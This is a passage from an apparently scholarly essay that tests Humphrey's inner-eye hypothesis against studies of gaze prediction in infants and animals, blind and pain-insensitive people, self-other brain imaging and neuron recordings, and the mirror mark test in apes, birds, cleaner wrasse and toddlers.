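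This result would be stronger evidence if its method were more reliable. Senju's team adapted the film from a 2007 experiment that measured infants' predictions by where they looked. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated that experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and their team included two of the original authors. In the second practice scene, the woman in the film had seen where the ball was, so infants could predict her reach without considering a false belief. Yet only 49 of the 90 infants with usable data looked to the correct side. In the main scene, where she was mistaken about the ball, 22 of those 49 looked where she should have expected to find it, about what guessing would produce.

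*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a 2025 multi-laboratory report, found a similar problem with an easier distinction, whether a person in a film knew something or was ignorant of it. The eye movements of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the predicted way.

Neither study used trick blindfolds, so neither directly contradicts Senju's finding. An unreliable measure is also more likely to hide a real difference between two groups than to create one. But with only 36 infants, the difference might have been due to chance, and the experiment needs a large replication. The measure's unreliability doesn't affect the gaze-following results, because Meltzoff and Brooks did not ask infants to predict anything.

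### Apes and dogs

Chimpanzees have had mixed success on versions of the goggles test. They did not prefer to beg for food from a person whose visor was see-through. Katja Karg and colleagues reported in 2015 that chimpanzees were also no more likely to follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask than of a person in an opaque one. But chimpanzees did better when the same team let them steal food from a human competitor. The food was in boxes whose lids looked equally opaque to the chimpanzees during the test, although they had learned beforehand that one lid was see-through from the other side. They preferred to steal from the box whose lid was opaque from both sides. Chimpanzees may make more effort to work out what others can see when they are competing for food, but researchers arrived at this explanation partly because chimpanzees had failed the other tasks.

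Kano and colleagues tested 47 apes in 2019 (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). Each ape spent a few minutes with an experimenter who held objects behind a screen of white cloth. For 24 of the apes the cloth was a mesh that looked opaque from a distance but was see-through from close up, and for the other 23 it was opaque at any distance. The next day all the apes watched the same film, in which an ape-like character called Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man hurries behind the screen, and Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether. The man comes back and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds.

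The apes who knew the screen as opaque spent more of this time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object. The apes who had seen through the screen showed no clear preference, which makes sense if they thought the man had watched the object leave and had no reason to search either box. Heyes had suggested that in experiments like Senju's, subjects who had used a trick barrier might find it less distracting and so notice more of the film. Kano's team checked for this and found that the two groups paid similar attention to the screen and to the object's movements.

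This is the best evidence that an animal other than a human uses its own experience of seeing to predict what someone else will do, but it is not very strong. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the six seconds, so the comparison includes only 30 animals. If the screen had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one the team found would turn up about once in thirty experiments. The groups did not differ in which box the apes looked at first. Kano and colleagues had some reason to trust looking time more, since other studies had found it more consistent, but the result remains uncertain because only one of the two measures showed a difference.

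Dogs failed a similar test, although they had learned how the barriers worked. Lonardo and colleagues used a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel, one with a transparent screen and the other with an opaque one. After the dogs had looked through both, the experimenter sat down out of sight and began chopping on a board. Of the 32 dogs in the main analysis, 23 went first to the tunnel that would let them see her. But when she later looked down one of the tunnels towards a bucket, the dogs tended to glance in the direction she was facing, regardless of whether an opaque screen blocked her view of the bucket.

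In a second experiment, the team forbade 60 other dogs to touch two pieces of food, then gave them the chance to steal. The dogs were slower to steal when the experimenter was hiding in the room than when she had left, but they did not start with the piece she couldn't see. They may have had too little reason to care which piece they took first, because nobody stopped them from eating both.

If the dogs can't solve this problem, knowing about one's own sight is not enough to understand someone else's. An animal must also apply that knowledge to others, and Humphrey's argument does little to explain how it comes to do so. Dogs also manage quite well without this step. They respond to whether a person's eyes are open, whether the room is dark and whether a visible barrier is in the way, all of which they could learn by watching people.

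### Birds that have stolen

Western scrub jays hide food and steal from one another's stores. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that jays with experience of stealing moved their food to new hiding places if another bird had watched them hide it, but not if they had hidden it in private. Jays that had watched other birds hide food but had never stolen any did not take this precaution.

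The natural explanation is that a jay that has stolen expects other birds to do what it would do. If so, it is relying on something like the similarity premise. But stealing also teaches a jay that food can disappear after another bird has seen where it is, and the jay could act on this without attributing any intention to the onlooker. In either case, the jay needs to have stolen, but the experiment does not show whether stealing has to feel like anything.

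Kano and colleagues cite both the jays and a 2016 study of ravens by Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues, which is closer to the goggles test. The ravens learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, when the peephole was open and they could hear a raven on the other side, they hid food as they do when a rival is watching, although they could see no other bird. Critics have explained this result, too, without supposing that the ravens thought about seeing.

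### People who have never seen

The stronger version of Humphrey's prediction is wrong about human beings. In 2019 Marina Bedny, Jorie Koster-Hale, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues reported a study of 25 adults who had been blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Both groups judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, including verbs of looking such as "peek" and "stare". The two groups gave almost indistinguishable answers on these verbs. Blind people evidently know that there are many ways of looking and how these differ, not merely that sighted people can avoid obstacles.

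Blind people also keep track of how others come to know things. In a 2014 brain-imaging study, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe had participants listen to stories about characters who learned something by seeing or hearing it. In a region that people use for thinking about other minds, the pattern of activity differed between the two cases in both blind and sighted adults.

In one respect, a person blind from birth has less to go on than Humphrey's imaginary monkey, which has no visual sensations but would still get information through its eyes, and might notice that it stopped getting any when it shut them. The blind person doesn't get even that information. But she has spent her life among people who talk about what they see, answer her questions and sometimes tell her that she has a stain on her sleeve. She can learn about sight from them, much as zoologists learned about the electric sense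 of fish. No monkey has that advantage, so these results don't show that an animal could do without experience of its own.

Humphrey's weaker prediction concerns how long blind people take to learn about sight, which studies of adults don't show. Blind children do tend to pass false-belief tasks late, as Candida Peterson and colleagues reported in 2000. But this may not support Humphrey, because blind children also miss facial expressions, pointing and much of what people around them are doing, so they have less evidence about other minds in general. The delay may have nothing to do with lacking visual sensations to use as a model.

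### People who have never felt pain

Humphrey admitted that his hypothesis suited emotions and motives better than sight, so pain should be a better case for him. Ramachandran, in his introduction to the volume he edited with Josephson, took Humphrey to mean that a person who had never felt pain could not meaningfully understand someone in pain. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, are in roughly this position. They can break a bone or burn a hand without it hurting.

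Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve such patients in 2006. The patients rated the pain in written or spoken descriptions about as highly as other people did, and they were about as ready to recognise pain in a face. But when they watched film clips of people getting hurt, with no face or cry to guide them, their pain ratings were lower and varied more, and they found the clips less unpleasant.

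This pattern is roughly what one would expect if first-hand experience were useful but replaceable. A face shows that someone is in pain, and a description can remind a patient of what others have said about similar accidents. An observer who sees only a trapped finger has to infer the pain from the injury, which most people can do from memory. Patients who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire gave higher ratings of pain, a link that the team did not find in the comparison group. Some patients may have learned to compensate by taking more interest in how others feel. Danziger and colleagues scanned patients with the condition in 2009 and found normal responses to other people's pain in some of the brain regions that respond to it in people without the condition.

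People who feel no pain from injuries have still been frightened and unhappy, so they may understand pain partly by extending what they know of other kinds of suffering. A person who had never had an unpleasant feeling would be a much stricter test of whether understanding an experience requires having had it, but there may be no such person.

If people make up for missing experiences mainly through language, first-hand experience should matter most to creatures that lack language. Humphrey's claim could therefore still hold for our ancestors. A good test would let some apes look through a new kind of barrier and let others only watch how a companion behaves behind it. If the second group needed far more time to work out what the companion could see, introspection would have a clear advantage. If they needed only a few more minutes, it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured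 introspection for this purpose.

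## Does the brain use the same circuits for one's own mind and for others'?

People use many of the same brain regions to think about their own minds and other people's, but finer measurements mostly show different patterns of activity, or different active neurons, in the two cases. Pain is the best candidate for a shared circuit, because treatments that change how much an electric shock hurts also seem to change how people respond when someone else gets one. Even for pain, it is hard to tell whether the brain reuses a model of the self or has one mechanism for everyone.

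If an animal uses its own hunger as a model for a companion's, we might expect the brain activity that represents its own hunger to recur when it thinks the companion is hungry. Goldman's simulation theory predicts this most clearly. Humphrey's early version makes a weaker prediction, because it requires a shared concept of pain but does not require the pain to be replayed. Carruthers and Gopnik would also expect shared circuits, because they think we apply one set of concepts to everyone. Nichols and Stich would expect much less sharing, because they propose separate mechanisms for understanding our own minds and other people's. Finding shared circuits would therefore count against Nichols and Stich but would not settle whether Humphrey or Carruthers is right.

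### Why overlap in a scan is weak evidence

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each of which covers thousands of neurons, as Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) point out in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel responded only to a person's own pain and the other half only to other people's. The voxel would look equally active in both cases, even though no neuron responded to both.

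A shared region may also have a very general function. The two regions that researchers cite most often as evidence of shared pain are the anterior insula, deep in a fold at the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) note that an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies found both among the regions most often active, whatever the task. The two regions might respond to anything important enough to demand attention. That would also explain why people who have never felt pain show normal responses to other people's pain in some of the same regions.

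### Judging oneself and judging others

Denny and colleagues (2012) combined 107 imaging studies in *A meta-analysis of functional neuroimaging studies of self- and other judgments*. Judgments about oneself and about others both activated the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the left temporoparietal junction, which is above and behind the ear. But within the medial prefrontal cortex, judgments about oneself tended to activate lower areas and judgments about others higher ones, and how high up the activity was predicted which kind of judgment a study had used.

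The review *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states of others?* describes a rival explanation for the difference in height. It may depend on whether a preference matters for the choice a person is making now, rather than on whose preference it is. People usually act on their own preferences and only think about other people's, so the two explanations are easy to confuse.

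A bigger problem here is that many of these tasks don't require introspection. In a common version, a participant rates how well an adjective such as "generous" describes her, then how well it describes someone else. She can decide that she is generous by remembering what she gave away last month, and her friends could judge her the same way. Overlapping brain activity in such a task might show only that she uses similar memories and concepts for both judgments.

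Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used tasks of this kind in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing across adult, clinical, and developmental samples*. They trained classifiers, programs that learn to recognise patterns, on brain scans of 21 adults and tested them on 211 other people. One classifier distinguished thinking about anyone's traits from counting syllables with 98% accuracy. Two others identified thinking about oneself with 82% accuracy and thinking about another person with 77% accuracy. The self and other patterns were easier to tell apart in healthy adults than in people with schizophrenia, and became more distinct with age during adolescence.

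This is good evidence of both a common pattern and separable ones, but the separable patterns don't imply separate models. Someone who used the same model for herself and her brother would still need to keep track of which of them she was thinking about, and a classifier might detect only that. *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing about the self and others* used electrodes on the brain, which track activity much faster than fMRI, and found that the two kinds of thought activate similar regions in a similar order. But two different calculations could easily involve the same regions in the same order, so timing doesn't settle the matter either.

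A person's confidence in a decision is closer to what Humphrey meant by a state available to introspection. Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, scanned people who monitored their own uncertainty on a perceptual task and also judged other people's. The parietal lobe represented external cues about uncertainty in a common way when people judged someone else or their own past self, but the uncertainty they attributed to others had its own representation in the frontal lobe. This is roughly what one would expect if people had direct access to their own uncertainty but had to infer other people's.

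### Similar others and a disrupted region

Neurons often respond less to something they have just responded to, an effect called repetition suppression. Researchers can use it to separate groups of neurons that an ordinary scan would blur together. If thinking about a friend reduces the response when a person then thinks about herself, the two thoughts probably involve some of the same neurons. Jenkins, Macrae and Mitchell (2008) used this method in *Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others*. The response to a question about oneself was weaker if the previous question had been about oneself or a similar person, but not if it had been about a dissimilar person.

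This fits the similarity premise well, since it suggests that people consult themselves only about others they think are like them. An extract from the paper in Bownds's blog post *Neuroimaging shows use of self thoughts to infer others' mental states* (2008) describes this habit as "a double-edged sword", because it may lead people to exclude minds that seem different from theirs. A simpler possible explanation is that the response drops because considering someone with similar views makes the next question about oneself easier to answer. The method also can't show whether people model their friends on themselves or the reverse.

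Researchers have to interfere with a brain region to find out whether it is needed for a task. Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014) did this in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, which tested the idea that people use the same simplified model of attention for themselves and for others. They also scanned 50 people who were judging, from a cartoon character's gaze and expression, how aware he was of an object beside him. The temporoparietal junction was more active when these cues conflicted, for instance when he looked at the object but his expression didn't suit it.

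Some of the same people later tried to detect a briefly flashed dot while a magnetic pulse disrupted the spot that had been active in their own scans. In 13 people, pulses to that spot affected detection differently on the two sides of the visual field, as expected if each pulse impaired sight on the opposite side. In 14 people, pulses two centimetres away had no clear effect.

This goes beyond overlap because it links judgments about Kevin to a change in the person's own seeing. But the samples were small, and finding a clear effect at one site and none at the other doesn't establish that the sites differ. The magnetic pulse affects about a centimetre of tissue, which holds far more neurons than a voxel. The temporoparietal junction also helps direct attention, which a person needs both to detect a faint dot and to weigh conflicting cues about a cartoon, so the shared process might be attention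 itself rather than a model of it.

### Pain

Pain is a better test than personality traits, because people don't need to infer from their past behaviour that a shock hurts. In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women who either received a painful shock or saw a signal that their partner, in the same room, was receiving one. The study included 16 couples, according to innovations-report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate were active in both cases, and more active in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. Regions that register where and how strongly something hurts responded only to the woman's own pain. Singer's team concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

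For years, most neuroscientists accepted some version of this. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes how the consensus has since weakened, partly because the shared activity may reflect arousal or bad feelings in general. Krishnan's team had earlier argued this in detail using multivariate pattern analysis, which measures how activity varies across many voxels and so can distinguish two states that make a region equally active overall.

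In a brain-imaging study, 28 people felt three levels of painful heat on an arm or foot. They also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries were their own. The researchers tested whether a pattern of brain activity could pick out the more painful of two conditions for each person, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. A pattern known from earlier work to track felt pain was right for everyone when the pain was their own, but only 32% of the time for the pictures. A new pattern, trained on the pictures, was right for everyone on the pictures but only 64% of the time on felt pain, which was not reliably better than guessing. Even within the insula and cingulate, where activity overlapped, the two patterns did not match. The picture pattern relied more on regions people use to think about minds.

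This makes it very unlikely that people understand someone else's injury by rerunning their own pain in full. However, the pictures differed from the heat in many ways besides whose body was involved. The analysis also looked for the pattern that best tracked each kind of pain, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed to find shared patterns might have detected them more easily. In *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) recorded from inside the brain and found that insula activity varied with how much pain people thought someone else was in.

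People in the study were also imagining their own injuries, so the comparison was partly between felt pain and imagined pain. This matters for Humphrey's hypothesis because, even if the two look different in the brain, a person could still model someone else on herself by imagining how an injury would feel. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that we replay pain to understand others than against the idea that we use ourselves as a model.

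Rütgen and colleagues instead changed the pain itself. They gave about half of 102 people a placebo that they presented as a strong painkiller. These people rated their own shocks as less painful than the control group did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also rated another person's shocks as less painful, by about 0.5, and found them less unpleasant to witness, by about 0.4, although the experimenters had told them that the other person's pain was unchanged. Activity in the insula and cingulate fell both for their own shocks and for the other person's.

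In a second experiment, 50 people received the sham painkiller, and half of them also received naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the sham painkiller's effects on their own pain and on their responses to the other person's pain. This result is more informative than another scan because it shows that changing someone's own pain can affect how they judge and react to somebody else's.

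If a painkiller reduces both a person's own pain and their empathy for someone else's, that doesn't show that the same neurons are responsible for both. A man who barely feels his own shocks may decide that the machine is weak and that the other person isn't suffering much. This could fit Humphrey's hypothesis, since the man would be using his own feeling as a guide to someone else's, but he would be mistaken because the other person had taken no painkiller. The effect on empathy also doesn't seem to extend to every aspect of pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports no effect specific to bodily sensation.

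A study from the same laboratory tried to rule out the influence of beliefs about painkillers. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, telling them that both pills were contrast agents for the scanner. On naltrexone, people rated their own shocks as less painful and another person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch, although the team had expected the drug to make shocks hurt more. People's estimates of how much the other person was suffering did not clearly change.

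The two ratings fell together, which is some support for a shared mechanism, but I would not put much weight on an effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The drug made no detectable difference to how long people could keep a hand in cold water, and a technical fault spoiled the brain scans. Braunstein and colleagues also note that other laboratories have yet to replicate the placebo results, although researchers have reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen.

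### What single neurons do

Electrodes that record from individual neurons avoid the problem with voxels. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from 212 neurons in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex of 11 people as they listened to short stories. In one story, the participant and Tom see a jar on a table, and the participant moves it to a cupboard after Tom leaves. The participant then had to say where Tom thinks the jar is. Forty-nine of the neurons responded differently depending on whether the other person's belief was true or false, and the team could use them together to tell which it was 78% of the time.

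The team recorded from another 112 neurons while four people judged their own beliefs. Some neurons again distinguished true beliefs from false ones, but most of these were not the ones that did so for other people's beliefs. When the team tried to decode a person's own beliefs from the neurons that tracked other people's, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

This is the clearest evidence for separate codes, and it is a problem for Carruthers and Gopnik as well as for Humphrey. But nobody can hold a belief while knowing it to be false, so participants had to imagine having false beliefs, which differs from introspecting a current belief. The recordings also cover only one small region, and a common code for belief might exist elsewhere.

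Recordings from studies of touch and movement show more overlap between self and other. *Population encoding of observed and actual somatosensations in the human posterior parietal cortex* describes neurons in one paralysed woman that responded similarly when she felt a touch and when she saw someone else touched in the same place. In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions in human posterior parietal and motor cortex*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded from two paralysed people while they either intended to lift, slide or rotate something or watched a hand do it. Among the units (single neurons, or several recorded together) that responded at all, 35% of those in the parietal region and 12% of those in the motor cortex responded in both situations.

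These parietal neurons resemble mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. Researchers first found mirror neurons in macaques, and many people took them to show that we understand others by silently repeating their actions. The main criticism is that a neuron's response to an action doesn't show that it helps the animal understand it. The neuron might fire because other parts of the brain have already recognised the action, or because the animal is preparing or suppressing its own movement. The new recordings make silent repetition less plausible, since the motor cortex responded only weakly to watching. When people had to intend one action while watching another, the parietal region represented the watched action only if it mattered for the task.

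Mirror neurons would give Humphrey's hypothesis little support anyway. His hypothesis is about how social animals understand each other's motives, and the same movement can have different motives. A man who reaches for a letter may want to read it or to burn it, and the reach looks the same. A brain can also match a movement it sees to one of its own without the animal introspecting.

Monkeys also have many neurons that respond only to their own actions or choices, or only to another's. *Pragmatic representations of self- and others' action in the monkey putamen* (2026) reports that, of 234 action-related neurons, 65% responded only to the monkey's own action, 13% only to the experimenter's and 22% to both. *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition* (2026) reports the same three types across several brain areas. In *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal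 cortex represents others' choices*, Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues (2017) found some neurons that predicted only the other party's choice, and others whose code changed depending on who was choosing. They describe this as a way of predicting others "beyond simulation".

### Reuse, a common mechanism or separate codes?

The answer probably depends on the mental state. Neuron recordings suggest that the brain encodes one's own beliefs and other people's beliefs separately. For the unpleasantness of pain, the drug and placebo experiments suggest a shared process, although it may be a general response to bad events. Regions such as the medial prefrontal cortex seem to contribute to thinking about both one's own mind and others' while keeping the two separate. In *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* (Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues, 2021), participants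 had to use private information for their own decisions but leave it out when predicting someone else's, and this region appeared important for doing so.

If the brain reuses a self-model to read others, changing how people experience their own states should change how they read other people's, as it did in the placebo experiments. The reverse need not happen. Yet Krishnan and colleagues cite experiments in which watching someone in pain made people's own pain worse, and Kelly's team disturbed people's own vision by targeting a site they had located with judgments about Kevin. A common mechanism would produce influence in both directions, but this evidence isn't decisive, because a reused self-model could also let other people's pain affect one's own.

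Nearly all the human evidence comes from adults and adolescents, who have had years to learn about other people by means other than introspection. A child might first understand jealousy through her own and later develop a separate way of representing her brother's. Separate neural codes in an adult therefore don't refute Humphrey's account of how the concept was first acquired. Shared codes wouldn't confirm it either, because a neuron could respond to both her jealousy and her brother's even if she had no introspective access to her own.

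## Does recognizing oneself in a mirror go with understanding others?

Toddlers who recognise themselves in a mirror are more likely to help someone in distress, at least in Western samples. Among animals the link is much weaker, partly because researchers disagree about which species recognise themselves. More basically, an animal might pass the usual test by knowing what its body looks like, without knowing anything about its own mind.

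### The mark test

Most animals treat their reflection as another animal, even after weeks with a mirror. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees can learn to recognize themselves. He tested only four, according to *Simian Selves*, a recent history of this research. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), Gallup describes keeping each chimpanzee alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and threatened, as they would with a stranger. After two or three days they began using the mirror to pick food from between their teeth and groom places they could not otherwise see.

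Gallup worried that others would not trust his impressions, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear, where the animal could see it only in a mirror. The dye had no smell, and he had tried it on his own skin to check that he couldn't feel it. Once the animals had woken, he counted how often they touched the marks with no mirror present. When he brought the mirror back, the chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often, and some sniffed their fingers afterwards. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before reacted to their reflection as if it were another chimpanzee and ignored the dye.

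Monkeys did not recognize themselves in mirrors. Gallup gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still failed. Yet monkeys can learn to find food with a mirror, so a general inability to use mirrors does not explain the failure.

Cecilia Heyes, who later proposed the goggles experiment, suspected that the chimpanzees touched their faces more as the anaesthetic wore off, and that some touches happened to land on the marks. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply that chimpanzees in later tests began touching the marks as soon as the mirror appeared, then lost interest. They also touched the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. This answers the worry about anaesthetic well, but Heyes also doubted that passing the test would show self-awareness, and that objection is harder to meet.

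### From mirrors to minds

Gallup argued in 1982 that the mark test reveals more than an ability to use mirrors. He reasoned that an animal can't work out who is in the mirror unless it already has a sense of self. An animal with a sense of self, he thought, can make itself the object of its own attention and then use its experience to model the experiences of others. Gallup and colleagues give the example of seeing someone carry a large box towards a door. You have been in that position yourself, so you can infer that they want to leave and have no free hand, and you hold the door open.

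Gallup's proposal is very close to the inner eye hypothesis and would give a practical way to tell which animals have an inner eye. It also makes the bold prediction that species that fail the mark test will show no intentional deception, grudges, gratitude, sympathy or empathy. These traits include both understanding others and caring about them, and Gallup expected both to require self-awareness.

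### Which animals pass?

Chimpanzees have the strongest record of recognizing themselves in mirrors, but many fail. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) notes that Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested 92 chimpanzees and saw clear self-exploration in only 21. Only half of those passed the mark test. Success was much more common among young adults than among younger or older chimpanzees.

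For other large-brained mammals the samples are tiny. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) count three passes among six orangutans and one among three Asian elephants. All four bottlenose dolphins passed, but dolphins have no hands, so researchers count turning the marked part of the body towards the mirror as a pass. Most gorillas fail, possibly because they avoid looking each other in the face, but Gallup and colleagues report that angling two mirrors so that an animal can't meet its own gaze doesn't lead it to inspect itself.

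The newest candidate is the beluga whale, but I don't think the evidence is strong enough to add it to the list. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed videos that a team member had recorded at the New York Aquarium in 2001. Two of the four whales seemed to use the mirror to look at themselves, and one of those two passed a single mark test out of a series.

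Magpies at first seemed to recognize themselves in mirrors. Prior and colleagues put a coloured sticker on the black throat feathers of five magpies and, as a control, a black sticker that felt the same but hardly showed. Two of the birds went for the mark significantly more often when it was coloured and they had a mirror. But when Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment with more magpies in 2020, the birds attended to their own bodies more in front of plain cardboard than in front of the mirror during the mark test. Soler's team had already warned about stickers in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* (2014). *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence of self-recognition in ravens, azure-winged magpies or carrion crows.

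### The fish that scrape their throats

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the throat skin of four wrasse that were used to mirrors. Three looked in the mirror and then scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* explains that the team chose the species partly because a wrasse normally bites a parasite when it sees one. A fish following only this habit should have bitten the mirror.

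*Self-Recognition in Animals* (Gallup and Anderson, 2020) reported convincing evidence of self-recognition only in humans and some great apes. Gallup told Hakai Magazine, in *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that wrasse have a "hardwired preoccupation" with such blemishes. He suggested that they might mistake the reflection for another fish and be showing it where its parasite was. Another worry was that the fish could feel the injection.

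The 2022 experiments by Kohda's team answer both objections fairly well. All 14 new fish scraped at a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. When the team injected the mark deeper, fish scraped with or without a mirror, which suggests that the normal mark doesn't itch. The team also put marked fish in neighbouring tanks separated by glass. None of the six scraped its throat, although each could see another fish with an apparent parasite, and this suggests that scraping isn't a signal.

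None of six fish scraped at a blue or green mark, so other animals may fail the test because they don't care about a meaningless spot. That may explain some failures, but it can't explain all of them. Monkeys that ignore a mark on the face will touch one on the wrist or belly, so they do care about marks. Marmosets with a dot of chocolate cream on their heads tried to eat it off the mirror.

Another result is a bigger problem for the claim that cleaner wrasse recognise themselves. Gallup's chimpanzees with no mirror experience ignored the dye, and he took this to show that the others had learned to recognise themselves. Yet when Kohda's team marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, five scraped their throats within two hours. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, and six of nine scraped. They conclude that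 wrasse can recognise themselves in as little as half an hour, and must have had a sense of self beforehand. In their favour, each of the six began to scrape only after a series of odd movements in front of the mirror, as if it had been checking whether the reflection copied it. But if inexperienced animals count as evidence for self-recognition whether they ignore the mark or scrape at it, they no longer serve as a control.

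Wrasse probably connect the mark in the mirror with their own throats. But the experiments come from one group and its collaborators, and Gallup and Anderson are right to want other laboratories to repeat them.

### Do the species that pass read minds better?

In *The Thief in the Mirror*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2008) discusses the idea that mirror recognition and the ability to take another's perspective appear together, both in evolution and in childhood. Writing before the failed replication, he thought magpies fitted this idea well, since a bird that steals has good reason to guess what other thieves intend.

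Ravens are a problem for the idea that self-recognition goes with understanding others. The ravens in the peephole experiment seemed to draw on their own experience of looking, yet ravens show no sign of passing the mark test. Either they can model another bird's view without recognising themselves, or the mark test misses self-recognition in ravens, or the peephole result has a simpler explanation. Among apes, orangutans pass the test although they live fairly solitary lives, while gorillas live in close groups and mostly fail. We would expect the opposite if complex social life produced self-recognition.

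Gallup and colleagues reply that monkeys fail the mirror test and also seem unable to take account of what other monkeys know. This fits their prediction, but great apes differ from monkeys in many ways besides self-recognition. If only a few lineages can pass the test, even a perfect match between passing and mindreading would be weak evidence, because large brains could explain both.

Evidence from fish weakens the link further. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, report that 37 of 38 wrasse have passed under suitable conditions, but they don't infer that wrasse have a theory of mind. They suggest that self-awareness may be necessary but not sufficient for mindreading. This claim is much weaker than Gallup's and much harder to test. They also think that many species' failures on the mark test are false negatives,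 so a species that read minds but ignored its reflection would not count against their claim.

### Toddlers who help

To test toddlers, researchers secretly dab rouge on the child's nose. Babies about a year old smile and babble at the reflection. From about 18 months some children touch their own noses, and most do by age two. Children also begin to comfort other people around this time.

According to the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition*, the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler reported in 1989 that toddlers who had just begun to recognise themselves also began to respond with empathy to other people's distress. In her view, children have to separate their own feelings from another person's before they can help. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the feeling, but may not know that the distress is the other baby's.

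Toddlers get better at almost everything in their second year, so the two abilities could appear together without being connected. But de Waal writes that the link holds after allowing for age, citing Bischof-Köhler and a 1992 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues. Gallup and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Johnson in which mothers pretended to be upset. Toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to help or comfort the mothers.

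Mirror self-recognition seems to be linked more to helping than to empathic concern. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* notes that toddlers' helping correlates with self-recognition, but that their empathic concern correlates with it only when mothers report recognition in a questionnaire, not when researchers test it directly. In *Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior*, toddlers whose parents rated their social understanding as better for their age more often brought a blanket to an adult who was cold, or a toy to one who was sad. However, the ratings combined mirror recognition with pride and the use of emotion words, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

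Perhaps self-recognition helps a child work out that the trouble is someone else's and what to do about it, without making her care more. A more mundane explanation is that a bold child is more likely both to rub her nose in front of a stranger and to walk over and offer him a toy.

The link may also depend on where children grow up. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that hardly any of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old touched the mark. The five-year-olds almost certainly knew that other people feel pain. The children may not have known what the adults expected, or may have thought it best to leave the mark alone. Joscha Kärtner and Heidi Keller point to Indian toddlers who helped before they could recognise themselves in a mirror. They suggest that these children caught the other person's sadness and helped because they shared in what that person was trying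 to do. Bischof-Köhler answers in her *Author reply* (2012) that something else in the experiment may have made the children sad and prompted them to help. She may be right about that experiment, but the Kenyan results still make it hard to treat passing the test as a requirement for empathy.

Passing the mirror test does not guarantee an understanding of other minds. Most children recognise themselves by age two, but many three-year-olds still fail the crayon-box question, which asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside the box will think it contains. Gallup and colleagues describe autistic children as poor at inferring what others think, and they cite the finding that up to 30% of these children never recognise themselves as evidence that the two abilities are linked. But by the same figure, at least 70% of autistic children do recognise themselves.

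### Knowing one's face and knowing one's mind

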